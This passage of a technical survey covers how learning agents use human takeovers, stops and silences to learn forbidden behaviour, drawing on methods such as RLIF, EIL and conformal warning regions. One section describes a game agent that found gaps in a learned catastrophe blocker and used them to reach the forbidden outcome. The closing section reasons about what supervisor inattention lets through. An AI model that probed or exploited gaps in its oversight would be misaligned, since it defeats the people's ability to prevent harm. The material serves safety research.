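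A human expert supervised the car on a sharp right turn for 24 rounds of 70 steps, with instructions to intervene as consistently as possible to prevent collisions and jerky steering. Every method started from the same very poor weights and one full demonstration.

| Method | Expert samples before collisions stopped | Total samples before collisions stopped | Final jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
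|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to take the corner safely with fewer expert samples and half as much driving in total. Its final policy also kept slightly further from obstacles. EIL drove more smoothly, with a final jerkiness close to the human driver's, while HG-DAgger's was almost twice as high as the human's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted mainly of abrupt recoveries. EIL also had the smooth driving that the expert had left alone, and it counted the swerves before each takeover as bad. With one expert, one corner and no figures for variation between runs, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

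The simulation results favoured EIL more clearly. It made the smallest errors in both a hallway and a corner, for any given number of expert or total samples. But the simulated expert used the same features and the same kind of score as the learner, with a fixed intervention threshold, so its takeovers fitted EIL's assumptions exactly. Changing that threshold changed how fast the agent learned.

A third experiment used a less consistent expert, a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. The agent learned a racing game from the image on the screen. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. Some good and bad states had ended up with the wrong label, as might also happen with an inexperienced human supervisor.

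### Learning from disengagements on sidewalks

When a person switches off a self-driving vehicle's automatic control, developers call this a disengagement, and they commonly measure progress by the average distance between disengagements. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, used disengagements as training data for a small wheeled robot that drives along sidewalks. A person followed the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomy if it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway. The person then put it back on the sidewalk, but the robot did not learn from how they did so.

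Kahn and colleagues' neural network takes the current camera image and a series of planned steering commands, and predicts, for each step ahead, the probability that the robot will be disengaged by then. While driving, the robot searches for the series of commands with the lowest total probability of disengagement, carries out the first command and plans again. In the training data, recorded runs often ended before the full series of commands. Kahn and colleagues filled in the missing steps with random commands and labelled them as disengagements, assuming that nothing the robot did after a failure would undo it. They also made half the examples in every training batch end in a disengagement, so that the network would be trained on enough of them.

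Kahn and colleagues collected 17.4 kilometres of driving in six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, LaND travelled an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for a cloned policy and 2.0 metres for an earlier reinforcement learning method that received −1 for each disengagement. After they collected data on another 1.3 kilometres and trained the network further, LaND's average distance on that same stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres.

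The comparison with cloning is less impressive than it looks, because the cloned policy copied driving recorded from LaND and the two weaker methods, with only the last 2 metres before each disengagement removed. Still, the results show that stops can be enough to teach a real robot a useful skill. The conditions were favourable, since the three kinds of failure were easy to recognise and the robot controlled only its steering, so it could not stand still to avoid being stopped.

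### Reinforcement learning from the takeover signal

EIL requires someone to choose the length of the pre-intervention window. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) leaves this to reinforcement learning. The method gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, including the supervisor's. It then runs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that other policies took, to find the policy with the highest total reward. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes interventions further in the future count less than imminent ones.

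In the drifting vehicle example, holding course at 5 metres receives −1 because it leads to the takeover at 6. Holding course at 4 metres receives 0 and leads to 5 metres, where the agent can still steer back in time. Once RLIF has learned this, it gives holding course at 4 metres a value of 0. If nothing the agent did at 5 metres could prevent the takeover, that value would be −γ, almost as low as the −1 for an action that leads directly to the takeover. EIL's two-step window would label holding course at 4 metres as bad in either case. RLIF can find the last point at which the agent could have avoided the takeover, but it needs enough experience to learn what each action leads to.

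RLIF relies on when the supervisor takes over and doesn't require the supervisor's actions to be good. Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, as when a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision.

Their theory separates the two. Let *V* be the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from the real task, which the agent never observes. The best possible policy earns *V**, and the policy that RLIF learns earns *V*_RLIF. The supervisor acts according to one policy, worth *V*_exp, but judges the agent by the standards of another, worth *V*_ref. The bound is

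*V** − *V*_RLIF ≤ min(*V** − *V*_ref, *V** − *V*_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the supervisor's intervention threshold, or how much worse the agent's action must look than the supervisor's own before the supervisor steps in. ε is the higher of the rates at which the learned policy disagrees with each of the supervisor's two policies. In words, the agent falls short of the best possible policy by no more than the better of the supervisor's two policies does, plus an allowance for errors too small to trigger a takeover. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the allowance is 2, compared with a highest possible total of 100.

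Luo and colleagues derive a similar bound for DAgger without the *V*_ref option, and conclude that RLIF is at least as good. This doesn't quite follow, because both results are upper limits, and ε may be smaller in DAgger's bound, where it covers disagreement with only one policy. The proof also assumes that the supervisor would not intervene against either of their own two policies, and that they intervene more than half the time when the gap exceeds δ and less than half the time otherwise. Pronovost and colleagues object that RLIF needs interventions informative enough to single out the desired behaviour.

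### How much the timing matters

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation, using programs as supervisors. A value-based supervisor stepped in about 95 per cent of the time when a reference estimate rated the supervisor's action sufficiently above the agent's, and about 5 per cent of the time otherwise. A random supervisor stepped in regardless of what the agent was doing. The results below are for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to walk. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

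| Supervisor's own skill | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 108.99 | 106.51 | 53.55 | 57.94 |
| About 70% | 99.66 | 75.62 | 44.75 | 20.49 |
| About 20% | 102.85 | 19.11 | 11.94 | 12.37 |

RLIF learned to walk well from a supervisor that could barely walk, as long as the takeovers came at the right moments. When the same supervisor took over at random, RLIF scored about as low as the supervisor itself. The supervisor's actions were equally poor in both cases, which is strong evidence that RLIF learned from the timing of the takeovers.

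The comparison with HG-DAgger is less even because HG-DAgger did not receive the same takeovers as RLIF. Its supervisor stepped in when the two actions differed by more than a set amount. With the best supervisor and random takeovers for most of the run, HG-DAgger scored 112.70, slightly more than RLIF.

The 20 per cent supervisor was also a much better judge than its skill suggests, because its reference estimate came from expert-quality data. When Luo and colleagues used an estimate from a 60 per cent expert instead, the score fell from 102.85 to 66.80, and with one from a 10 per cent expert it fell to 33.55. RLIF can thus make up for a supervisor's poor control, but not for poor judgement. People may well be better at judging than at control, though perhaps by a smaller margin than this supervisor.

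The timing of takeovers did not fully explain RLIF's results either. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, random takeovers by a 40 per cent supervisor led to a score of 103.90, close to the 108.42 from value-based takeovers. In all these tasks, RLIF's dataset initially included some recordings of expert behaviour, which may have helped.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm, which started with five imperfect demonstrations of each task. The person's takeovers were the only source of reward. In six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it then succeeded in all 20 trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

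### Moving the label

RLIF penalizes a single step, but the reason for a takeover may lie in other steps. In *Q-OIL*, for example, the stalls that prompted takeovers involved more than one bad action. Later methods have tried putting the label in several other places.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend it into the future. When the person takes over, their program predicts the next few states the agent would have reached by repeating its action. It assumes that in each of them the person would still prefer his or her own action to the agent's. If the supervisor takes over at 3 metres, the agent may thus learn to steer back at 4, 5 and 6 metres as well, without having been there. Training uses the loss

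−log σ(β log π(*a*⁺|*s*) − β log π(*a*⁻|*s*))

where *a*⁺ is the person's action, *a*⁻ is the agent's, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy π makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

These extra labels are guesses, since nobody acted in the predicted states. Labeling further ahead covers more of the states the agent might reach, but the person's action at the takeover is less likely to be right in those later states. Cai and colleagues prove a bound with one term for the error from uncovered states and one for the error from wrong labels. In their driving simulator, labeling four steps ahead, or less than half a second, worked best.

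They also tested how much the rejected actions contribute, using a program as the supervisor. The full method reached its destination in 81 per cent of test drives. Copying the supervisor's actions without the preference loss gave 42 per cent, and replacing the rejected actions with random ones gave 38 per cent. The preference loss alone gave only 4 per cent. The rejected actions were therefore valuable, but only when combined with examples of what to do.

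With a human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the method succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives. Intervention Weighted Regression succeeded in 23 per cent and EIL in only 1 per cent, although EIL used more than twice as much human driving. EIL did much better on the small car, possibly because the small car's score used a few well-chosen features, while the agent in the simulator had to learn from 259 sensor readings.

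Other researchers adjust the label for the operator's reaction time. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) trains a network to detect mistakes by a robot that assembles sandwiches. It labels the robot's behaviour as bad from 1.5 seconds before each takeover and leaves out the 3.5 seconds before that, because it is unclear whether the mistake had already begun. Adding these labels to a set of hand-marked mistakes raised the detector's average precision (1 is perfect) from 0.38 to 0.82, and the share of mistakes it flagged before the operator reacted from 35 to 95 per cent. The test labels also came from takeovers, so the precision figures measure how well the network predicts what the operator will do and don't independently show that the robot had made a mistake.

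Sa and colleagues then used the detector to try to improve Intervention Weighted Regression. When they removed the robot's own behaviour wherever the detector marked it as failing, the share of completed sandwiches rose from 70 to 85 per cent. The difference is three sandwiches out of 20, which could easily be due to chance.

An operator who takes control of a humanoid robot's whole body often hesitates or pulls back its hands while getting used to its position. *ROVE* (2026) therefore places a large penalty at the end of this adjustment period rather than at the takeover, so that the value estimate counts the hesitation as part of the failure and only the later actions as recovery. On the same two tasks, HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot it trained often hesitated too.

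The takeover can also supply rejected actions. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the robot's policy continues to propose actions at fixed intervals while the person is in control. Unless the person accepts a proposal when handing back control, the program pairs it with what the robot did next and treats the proposal as the rejected option. A short takeover may fall between two proposals and provide no pairs.

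In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn from takeovers, an annotator marks each failure as an interval rather than a single moment. The interval usually spans 10 to 40 video frames, from the earliest point where the failure could have begun to the point where it had certainly occurred. This better reflects what people can tell from a recording, but it brings back the manual work that labels from takeovers were supposed to avoid.

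If the agent also receives a reward for finishing the task, a takeover can mislead it in the opposite direction. When a person rescues a failing run and completes the task, the algorithm may credit the success to the agent's earlier mistakes. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called TORL-VLA that blocks this credit at the moment of the takeover. The survey recommends recording in every log who acted at each step and why control changed hands.

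Some recent systems let a program decide when to take over. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning program decides when to help the robot and when to return control, based on rewards from the task. Across five real tasks, people had to intervene 0.77 per cent of the time, compared with 54.03 per cent for a system that relied on a human operator, and the average success rate was 6 percentage points higher. But the program steps in based on its own estimate of what will earn more reward, so its timing is not evidence of what a person would refuse to tolerate.

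## How precisely do corrections locate the edge of a forbidden region?

Takeovers and stops divide the states an agent visited into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They locate the boundary more or less precisely depending on where they occur and what the learner assumes about the states in between. The boundary is easiest to find with an ideal supervisor, who notices every violation and reacts at once. Real supervisors miss errors and respond late, and both make the boundary harder to find.

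### An ideal supervisor and a single number

Suppose the drifting vehicle's boundary *b* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 metres. The supervisor stays silent at 6 metres and stops the vehicle at 7. The silence means that positions up to 6 metres are allowed, and the stop means that positions from 7 metres outwards are forbidden. So *b* lies between 6 and 7 metres, a tenth of the original range. One bit of information halves the range, so the silence and the stop together provide log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

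The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on which positions are tested. If the supervisor gives verdicts on *n* randomly chosen positions, these and *b* make *n* + 1 random points, which divide the 10 metres into *n* + 2 intervals with an expected length of 10/(*n* + 2) each. The remaining gap consists of the two intervals on either side of *b*, so its expected length is 20/(*n* + 2) metres. Binary search tests the midpoint of the remaining gap every time, which leaves 10/2ⁿ metres after *n* verdicts.

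| Remaining gap | Verdicts needed, random positions | Verdicts needed, binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre or less | 18 | 4 |
| 10 centimetres or less | 198 | 7 |
| 1 centimetre or less | 1,998 | 10 |

Random testing is slow because most of the positions it tries soon fall where the learner already knows the answer. Binary search gets a full bit from every verdict, the most a yes-or-no answer can convey.

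However, this method requires many violations. On average, half of its verdicts are stops, and each stop means the vehicle was in the forbidden region. Narrowing the gap to 10 centimetres takes seven verdicts, including three or four stops. A vehicle that moves outwards in steps of 10 centimetres gets the same precision from a single stop, although it needs about 50 verdicts on average. If the vehicle moves outwards continuously, a supervisor who reacts at once will stop it at *b*, so one stop locates the boundary exactly.

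### Why one stop settles little in many dimensions

These calculations assume that if 7 metres is forbidden, so is every position beyond it. If the supervisor's tolerance also depends on speed, the boundary is a curve on a chart of offset against speed, and a stop at 6 metres and 50 kilometres per hour fixes one point on it. That stop doesn't show whether 6 metres would have been acceptable at 30 kilometres per hour. If the vehicle's heading matters too, the boundary is a surface, and a stop still fixes only one point.

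The number of verdicts needed to locate the boundary grows quickly with the number of quantities it depends on. With ten offsets a metre apart, binary search needs up to four verdicts to find the first forbidden offset at one speed, so ten speeds need up to 40. If the boundary depends on five quantities besides the offset, each with ten levels, there are 100,000 combinations and the agent may need 400,000 verdicts. Each further quantity with ten levels multiplies the total by ten.

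An agent can avoid this only by assuming something about the boundary, such as that going faster never makes an offset safer. A stop then means that the same offset is unsafe at all higher speeds, and silence means that it is safe at all lower ones. The agent can start at the largest offset and the lowest speed, then move to the next smaller offset after each stop and the next higher speed after each silence. It can trace the boundary across the whole ten-by-ten grid this way in at most 19 verdicts.

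A stronger assumption is that the boundary is flat, meaning that the supervisor steps in when some weighted sum of the six quantities reaches a fixed limit. Six stops in sufficiently different states then determine all six weights. But six stops can't show whether the real boundary is curved, because a flat boundary can be drawn through any six points.

A complicated forbidden region can be simple to describe with the right feature. Chou and colleagues describe a robot crossing hilly ground, where it slips if the slope is too steep. The forbidden region forms irregular patches on a map, but it is just the ground where the slope is at or above a single limit. Their method divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into steps of 0.005 and recovered the true limit of 0.05 from one demonstration. However, the method was given slope as the relevant feature in advance, and an agent usually can't tell from a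 stop which feature mattered.

### Cutting away candidates with directional corrections

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, also rely on known features, and they need only the direction of a correction. Their robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and plans again. It looks for a plan with a low task cost *J* that keeps the following sum below zero:

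*g* = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ

The features φ are known functions of the plan, and the *r* weights θ are unknown. Each possible set of weights is a point in *r*-dimensional space, and at first these points fill a box.

A correction such as "left" or "down" removes some of them. Xie and colleagues assume that the person is trying, on average, to reduce

*J* − γ ln(−*g*)

where γ is a constant. The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary, where *g* is 0, so the person cares more about safety there and less about the task. They also assume that the person corrects the robot while its plan is still permitted, since it is no use correcting a vehicle after it has crashed.

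A candidate remains if, under its weights, the plan was permitted and the correction did not make things worse. For example, if the person pushes the robot away from its target, the remaining candidates are those under which the push gained enough safety to justify the detour. Each condition sets a flat boundary in the space of candidates, because the weights enter *g* only as multipliers.

One of these cuts always passes through the weights that the robot is currently using. If those weights lie near the edge of the remaining set, the cut may remove only a sliver. The robot therefore uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set, and any cut through that point removes at least 1/*r* of the volume. It follows that the robot needs no more than

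*K* = ⌈ln(τᵣρʳ / *V*₀) / ln(1 − 1/*r*)⌉

corrections. *V*₀ is the volume of the initial box, ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that the person would accept, and τᵣ is the volume of an *r*-dimensional ball of radius 1. The brackets mean rounding up.

Xie and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, a box of volume 64 and a ρ of 0.02. The formula gives a limit of 16 corrections, though the paper prints 17.28, apparently because its calculation leaves out τᵣ. Over 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.76 on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.38. With ten weights and the same box width and ρ, the limit would be 560. The limit grows a little faster than the square of the number of weights, but far more slowly than the tenfold increase per quantity on a grid.

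Fifteen people then used the method in two simulation games. They pressed keys to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a narrow slot. Neither robot was given the position of its gate or slot. People succeeded in 89.3 per cent of trials in both games, with an average of 15.7 corrections per successful trial for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same people taught a real arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past, and corrected the arm by pushing it. They succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials, with an average of 6.88 corrections.

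Those figures measure task success, which the robot could achieve with a very incomplete boundary. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept flying too high and most of the corrections came near the top edge. The average learned boundary matched only the top edge of the gate. Xie and colleagues expect a drone with this boundary to fail if its target is below the gate.

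The cuts are also permanent. If a person presses the wrong key, the cut may remove the correct weights, and no later correction can restore them. Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in the user studies. Stops can't remove the correct weights because they only reset the robot, and the method learns nothing from them.

### Inferring the forbidden region from whole runs

An ideal supervisor's stop identifies the offending state, but often the feedback shows only that something in a run was unsafe. For these cases, Chou and colleagues represent the space as a grid in which each cell is either 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). Every cell on a safe path must be 0, and at least one cell on an unsafe path must be 1. A solver looks for markings that meet all these conditions. If no such marking exists when a particular cell is set to 0, that cell must be unsafe.

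The unsafe paths are again the more efficient ones that the demonstrator did not take. In continuous space there are infinitely many, so the program samples them at random. It starts from one of these paths and alters it by a random distance in a random direction, provided that the new path is still physically possible and more efficient than the demonstration. Then it repeats the process. Altering only a short stretch of a demonstration works best, because few states could then be what makes the new path unsafe.

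In the five-by-five grid world, the generated paths narrowed the possibilities after every demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Possible forbidden regions, safe paths only | With generated unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Chou and colleagues also prove that such a method can identify a state as unsafe with certainty only if the state lies no further inside the forbidden region than the agent travels in one step. To be certain that one state on a path is unsafe, the learner must know that all the others are safe, so the unsafe state is one step away from a safe one. As the steps get shorter, the set of states that the learner can identify as unsafe with certainty shrinks to the boundary.

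An ideal supervisor stops the vehicle before it gets more than one step into the forbidden region, so all the negative evidence comes from the edge. This is the best evidence for locating the edge, but it leaves the interior unexplored, so the agent would never discover a good lane on the far side of a ditch.

Gaps may remain even along the edge. When the demonstrator aims to take the shortest path, the method can't determine with certainty whether cells beside a long straight edge are forbidden, because no shortcut passes through just one of them. Chou and colleagues fill these gaps by preferring markings in which neighbouring cells agree. In one test, this recovered a U-shaped region without error. The preference is another assumption about shape, however, and the markings it adds are not certain. The number of cells also multiplies with each added dimension, which they call the method's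 largest shortcoming.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) takes a statistical approach to the same problem. A person watches a whole run, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The program gives every state in a segment that segment's label and trains a classifier on these labels. With enough data, the classifier classifies a state as unsafe if it appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

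If the person labels correctly, an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the classifier marks it unsafe. It may also mark a harmless state unsafe if that state often precedes an unsafe one. For example, if most segments in which the vehicle reaches 5 metres also take it past a boundary at 6, the agent will learn that 5 metres is forbidden. The learned boundary can therefore be too strict but not too lenient, as long as the labelled segments cover every state. Chirra and colleagues expect more data or shorter segments to reduce the error, but only one-state segments are sure to eliminate it, and they take the most work to label.

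### How many stops a guarantee needs

Another common assumption is that states close to a past violation are probably unsafe too. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use it to build a warning system with a guaranteed miss rate. A person watches repeated runs of a fixed policy and stops each one when it first becomes unsafe. The program keeps the *N* states at which the stops occurred. The user chooses ε, the share of future errors that the system may miss. The program then sets a warning distance:

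1. For each stopped state, measure the distance to the nearest other stopped state.
2. Sort these *N* distances from smallest to largest.
3. Find *k*, which is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up, and use the *k*th distance as the radius *r*.
4. Give a warning whenever the robot comes within *r* of any stopped state.

The suspected unsafe region is thus a set of overlapping balls, one around each stop. Feldman and colleagues turn interventions into a cut-off using conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on the ranks of the recorded values. HG-DAgger also derives its doubt threshold from interventions, but it averages the values instead.

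Suppose the next error arises in the same way as the previous *N*, and all *N* + 1 error states are ranked by the distance to their nearest neighbour, shortest first. The new state is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *N* + 1. The chance that its rank is at most *k* is therefore *k*/(*N* + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because of how the program chose *k*. The program measured the earlier distances without the new state, but including it could only have shortened them. The radius is therefore, if anything, too large, and the guarantee still holds.

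The *k*th distance exists only if *k* is no larger than *N*, so a 90 per cent guarantee needs at least nine stops. With nine stops, *k* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the radius is the largest of the nine distances. With eight stops, *k* is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight distances. By the same calculation, a 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99 stops and a 99.9 per cent guarantee needs at least 999.

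These numbers don't depend on how many dimensions the problem has, because the guarantee is about the share of this policy's future errors that will fall inside the warning region, not about where the boundary is. A region that covered every possible state would catch all of those errors. In many dimensions, the boundary is harder to locate because a few stops tend to be far apart. The radius is then large, and the warning region includes many safe states, where it raises false alarms.

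Feldman and colleagues also use states from safe runs, which gave fewer false alarms in their drone simulations than using stops alone. They replace the distance to the nearest stop with that distance minus the distance to the nearest safe state. The rank argument works for any such measure, so the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of stops, so a particular set may do worse. In a simpler version of the method, with a fixed scoring rule and nine stops, the cut-off is the highest of the nine scores. The chance that all nine come from the lowest 80 per cent of scores is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. In that case, a system with a 90 per cent guarantee would catch fewer than 80 per cent of errors.

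The first tests used a simulated drone with a nine-dimensional state and a planner that did not know about four obstacles. The drone crashed in 52 per cent of runs. The simulator acted as the supervisor and ended each run at the moment of collision, so no collision went unrecorded. With 25 collisions as data and an ε of 0.2, the warning system prevented every collision in 50 test runs, though it interrupted many of them.

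Feldman and colleagues then had the drone respond to warnings by steering towards a recorded safe flight. With an ε of 0.1, the collision rate fell from 52 to 14 per cent. Forbidding the planner to enter the warning region reduced it only to 32 per cent. With the region forbidden, the drone flew differently, and its collisions were concentrated at the corners of obstacles, which the region did not cover. An agent that uses a learned boundary changes where its errors occur, and the guarantee applies only to errors like the earlier ones.

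The system also misses kinds of failure that are absent from its data. When all the data came from flights that started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose as more test flights started in the other half, where the drone hit different pillars. When at least a minority of the flights in the data came from each half, the miss rate stayed close to its target.

A researcher watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Using only camera images from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, the system kept its average miss rate below ε on the remaining flights, so the guarantee held on average with a human supervisor. In another experiment, a researcher flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights for faults such as passing too close to a table or going through a ladder. Real flights with the modified policy went higher over the table and around the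 ladder. A single person supplied the labels in each experiment, so the results show that the system can learn one observer's standards but don't show whether different observers would agree.

A region that is too large may do little harm. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, consider a supervisor who ends a run, with no further reward, whenever the agent leaves a chosen set of states. If an expert never visits the excluded states, the best policy under this rule earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert sometimes does visit them, the loss relative to the expert is at most

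*H* × Σ *h*(*s*)

where *H* is the number of steps in a run, *h*(*s*) is the probability that the expert visits state *s* during a run, and the sum covers the excluded states. Each step earns between 0 and 1. If a run has 100 steps and the probabilities add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. An agent can thus do its task well with a boundary that is badly wrong, provided that the routes a competent person would take remain open.

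### Training a program to block catastrophes

A careful agent can take a very long time to accumulate nine or 99 stops. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Trial without Error*, when they tried to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as an action that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

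Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it before it took effect, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. This is as close as a person can come to the ideal supervisor. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it might block harmless actions, to avoid letting catastrophic ones through. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training.

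They chose a catastrophe for each of three games, always one that the overseer could prevent at the last moment.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

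Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked perfectly on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But the Pong boundary is very simple, since it is a single height on the screen, much like *b* on the road.

Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were free to commit them after an initial period of human oversight. The penalties alone never stopped these agents completely. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off further learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action. The agents probably kept making the error because, after avoiding it for long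 enough, they had no recent examples of it, and further training overwrote what they had learned.

#### The cost of rare labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time that a blocker requires as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

where *t* is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is here the number of observations per catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. At that rate, even the 99 stops required for a 99 per cent guarantee would take 92 days.

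To reduce the human effort required, Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them, and letting the person take a break while the agent is in familiar or obviously safe territory. Chirra and colleagues similarly request labels only for runs that contain enough states not seen in earlier labelled runs, so requests become rarer as the agent runs out of new states to visit. This avoids asking for the same verdict twice, but it falls short of binary search because an unfamiliar state may be nowhere near the boundary.

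#### An agent that finds the gaps

In Road Runner, the boundary was more complicated and the agent had a reason to cross it. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently did not recognise the danger in this unusual position. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

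Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching at random for examples that fool the Blocker. A learned boundary may be accurate almost everywhere and still fail, because a reward on the far side draws the agent to the places where the boundary is wrong. The conformal guarantee is not designed for a test this hard, since it depends on future errors resembling past ones. *UniIntervene++*, whose learned program also determines when to intervene, keeps human takeover as a fallback.

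Some of the gaps came from mistakes by the human overseers. Saunders and colleagues found wrong labels among the 20,000 frames they had used to train the failed Blocker. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

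## What can an agent conclude when nobody intervenes?

A supervisor's silence is evidence that a behaviour is permitted. The evidence is stronger when the supervisor would have been more likely to step in had the behaviour been forbidden. It would be proof if the supervisor always stepped in, but real supervisors miss some errors.

### Counting silent occasions

Let *q* be the probability that the supervisor catches a violation, and suppose for now that he or she never steps in without cause. The vehicle holds course at 6 metres on *n* separate occasions and nobody intervenes. If this is permitted, silence was certain. If it is forbidden, the supervisor missed it every time, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ as long as the misses are independent of one another. Bayes' rule then gives

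odds that it is forbidden = prior odds × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the behaviour was initially as likely to be forbidden as permitted, the probability that it is forbidden is now (1 − *q*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ). This falls below 5 per cent once (1 − *q*)ⁿ is less than 1/19.

| Share of violations caught, *q* | Silences needed to fall below 5% | Silences needed to fall below 0.1% | Average misses before the first stop, if forbidden |
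|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 31 | 4 |

The last column shows the expected number of violations an agent commits before the first intervention when it learns this way. If a supervisor catches a fifth of violations, an agent that keeps trying a forbidden behaviour will commit four, on average, before anyone stops it.

The number of silences needed also depends on the starting odds. If the agent has good reason to think that only a tenth of its behaviour is forbidden, four silences are enough at a *q* of 0.2, instead of 14.

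Supervisors also step in when nothing is wrong. Let *f* be the probability that they do so on an occasion when the behaviour is permitted. A stop then multiplies the odds that the behaviour is forbidden by *q*/*f*, and a silence multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*). These factors are called likelihood ratios. With an *f* of 0.05, they are:

| *q* | Effect of a stop on the odds | Effect of a silence on the odds | Silences needed to fall below 5% |
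|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 18 | × 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.2 | × 4 | × 0.84 | 18 |
| 0.05 | × 1 | × 1 | Never |

With the second supervisor, it takes about eight silences to offset the evidence from one stop. The third supervisor steps in equally often whether or not anything is wrong, so neither a stop nor a silence is evidence of whether something is wrong.

### Many silences from one supervisor

The formula multiplies by 1 − *q* for every silence because it assumes that misses are independent. Suppose a supervisor catches everything in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The average *q* is still 0.9, but if the behaviour is forbidden, a whole run of silence has a probability of 0.1 however long the run is. From even odds, the first silence lowers the probability that the behaviour is forbidden to 9.1 per cent, and further silences in the same run don't change it. If the supervisor watches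 only one run in five, the probability falls only to 44.4 per cent and stays there for the rest of the run.

A supervisor's attention comes and goes within a run, so the correct estimate usually lies between the two calculations. Still, if a robot receives 20 commands a second and its supervisor glances away for one second, it will log 20 steps without an intervention. An agent that counts those steps as 20 separate judgments will be far too confident.

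A stop elsewhere in the run makes silence more informative, because it shows that somebody was watching, at least around that time. Silences from different days are also more informative than the same number from one day. Neither helps if the supervisor can't see one side of the vehicle or has unusually lax standards, since those faults persist from run to run, but a second supervisor might not share them.

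### What silence can mean

A low *q* can have several causes, and even an attentive supervisor's silence may not be praise. When nobody steps in:

- The supervisor may have seen the behaviour and approved of it.
- The supervisor may not have been paying attention.
- The supervisor may have thought the behaviour poor but not bad enough to be worth interrupting.
- The supervisor may have been waiting to see whether the agent would recover.
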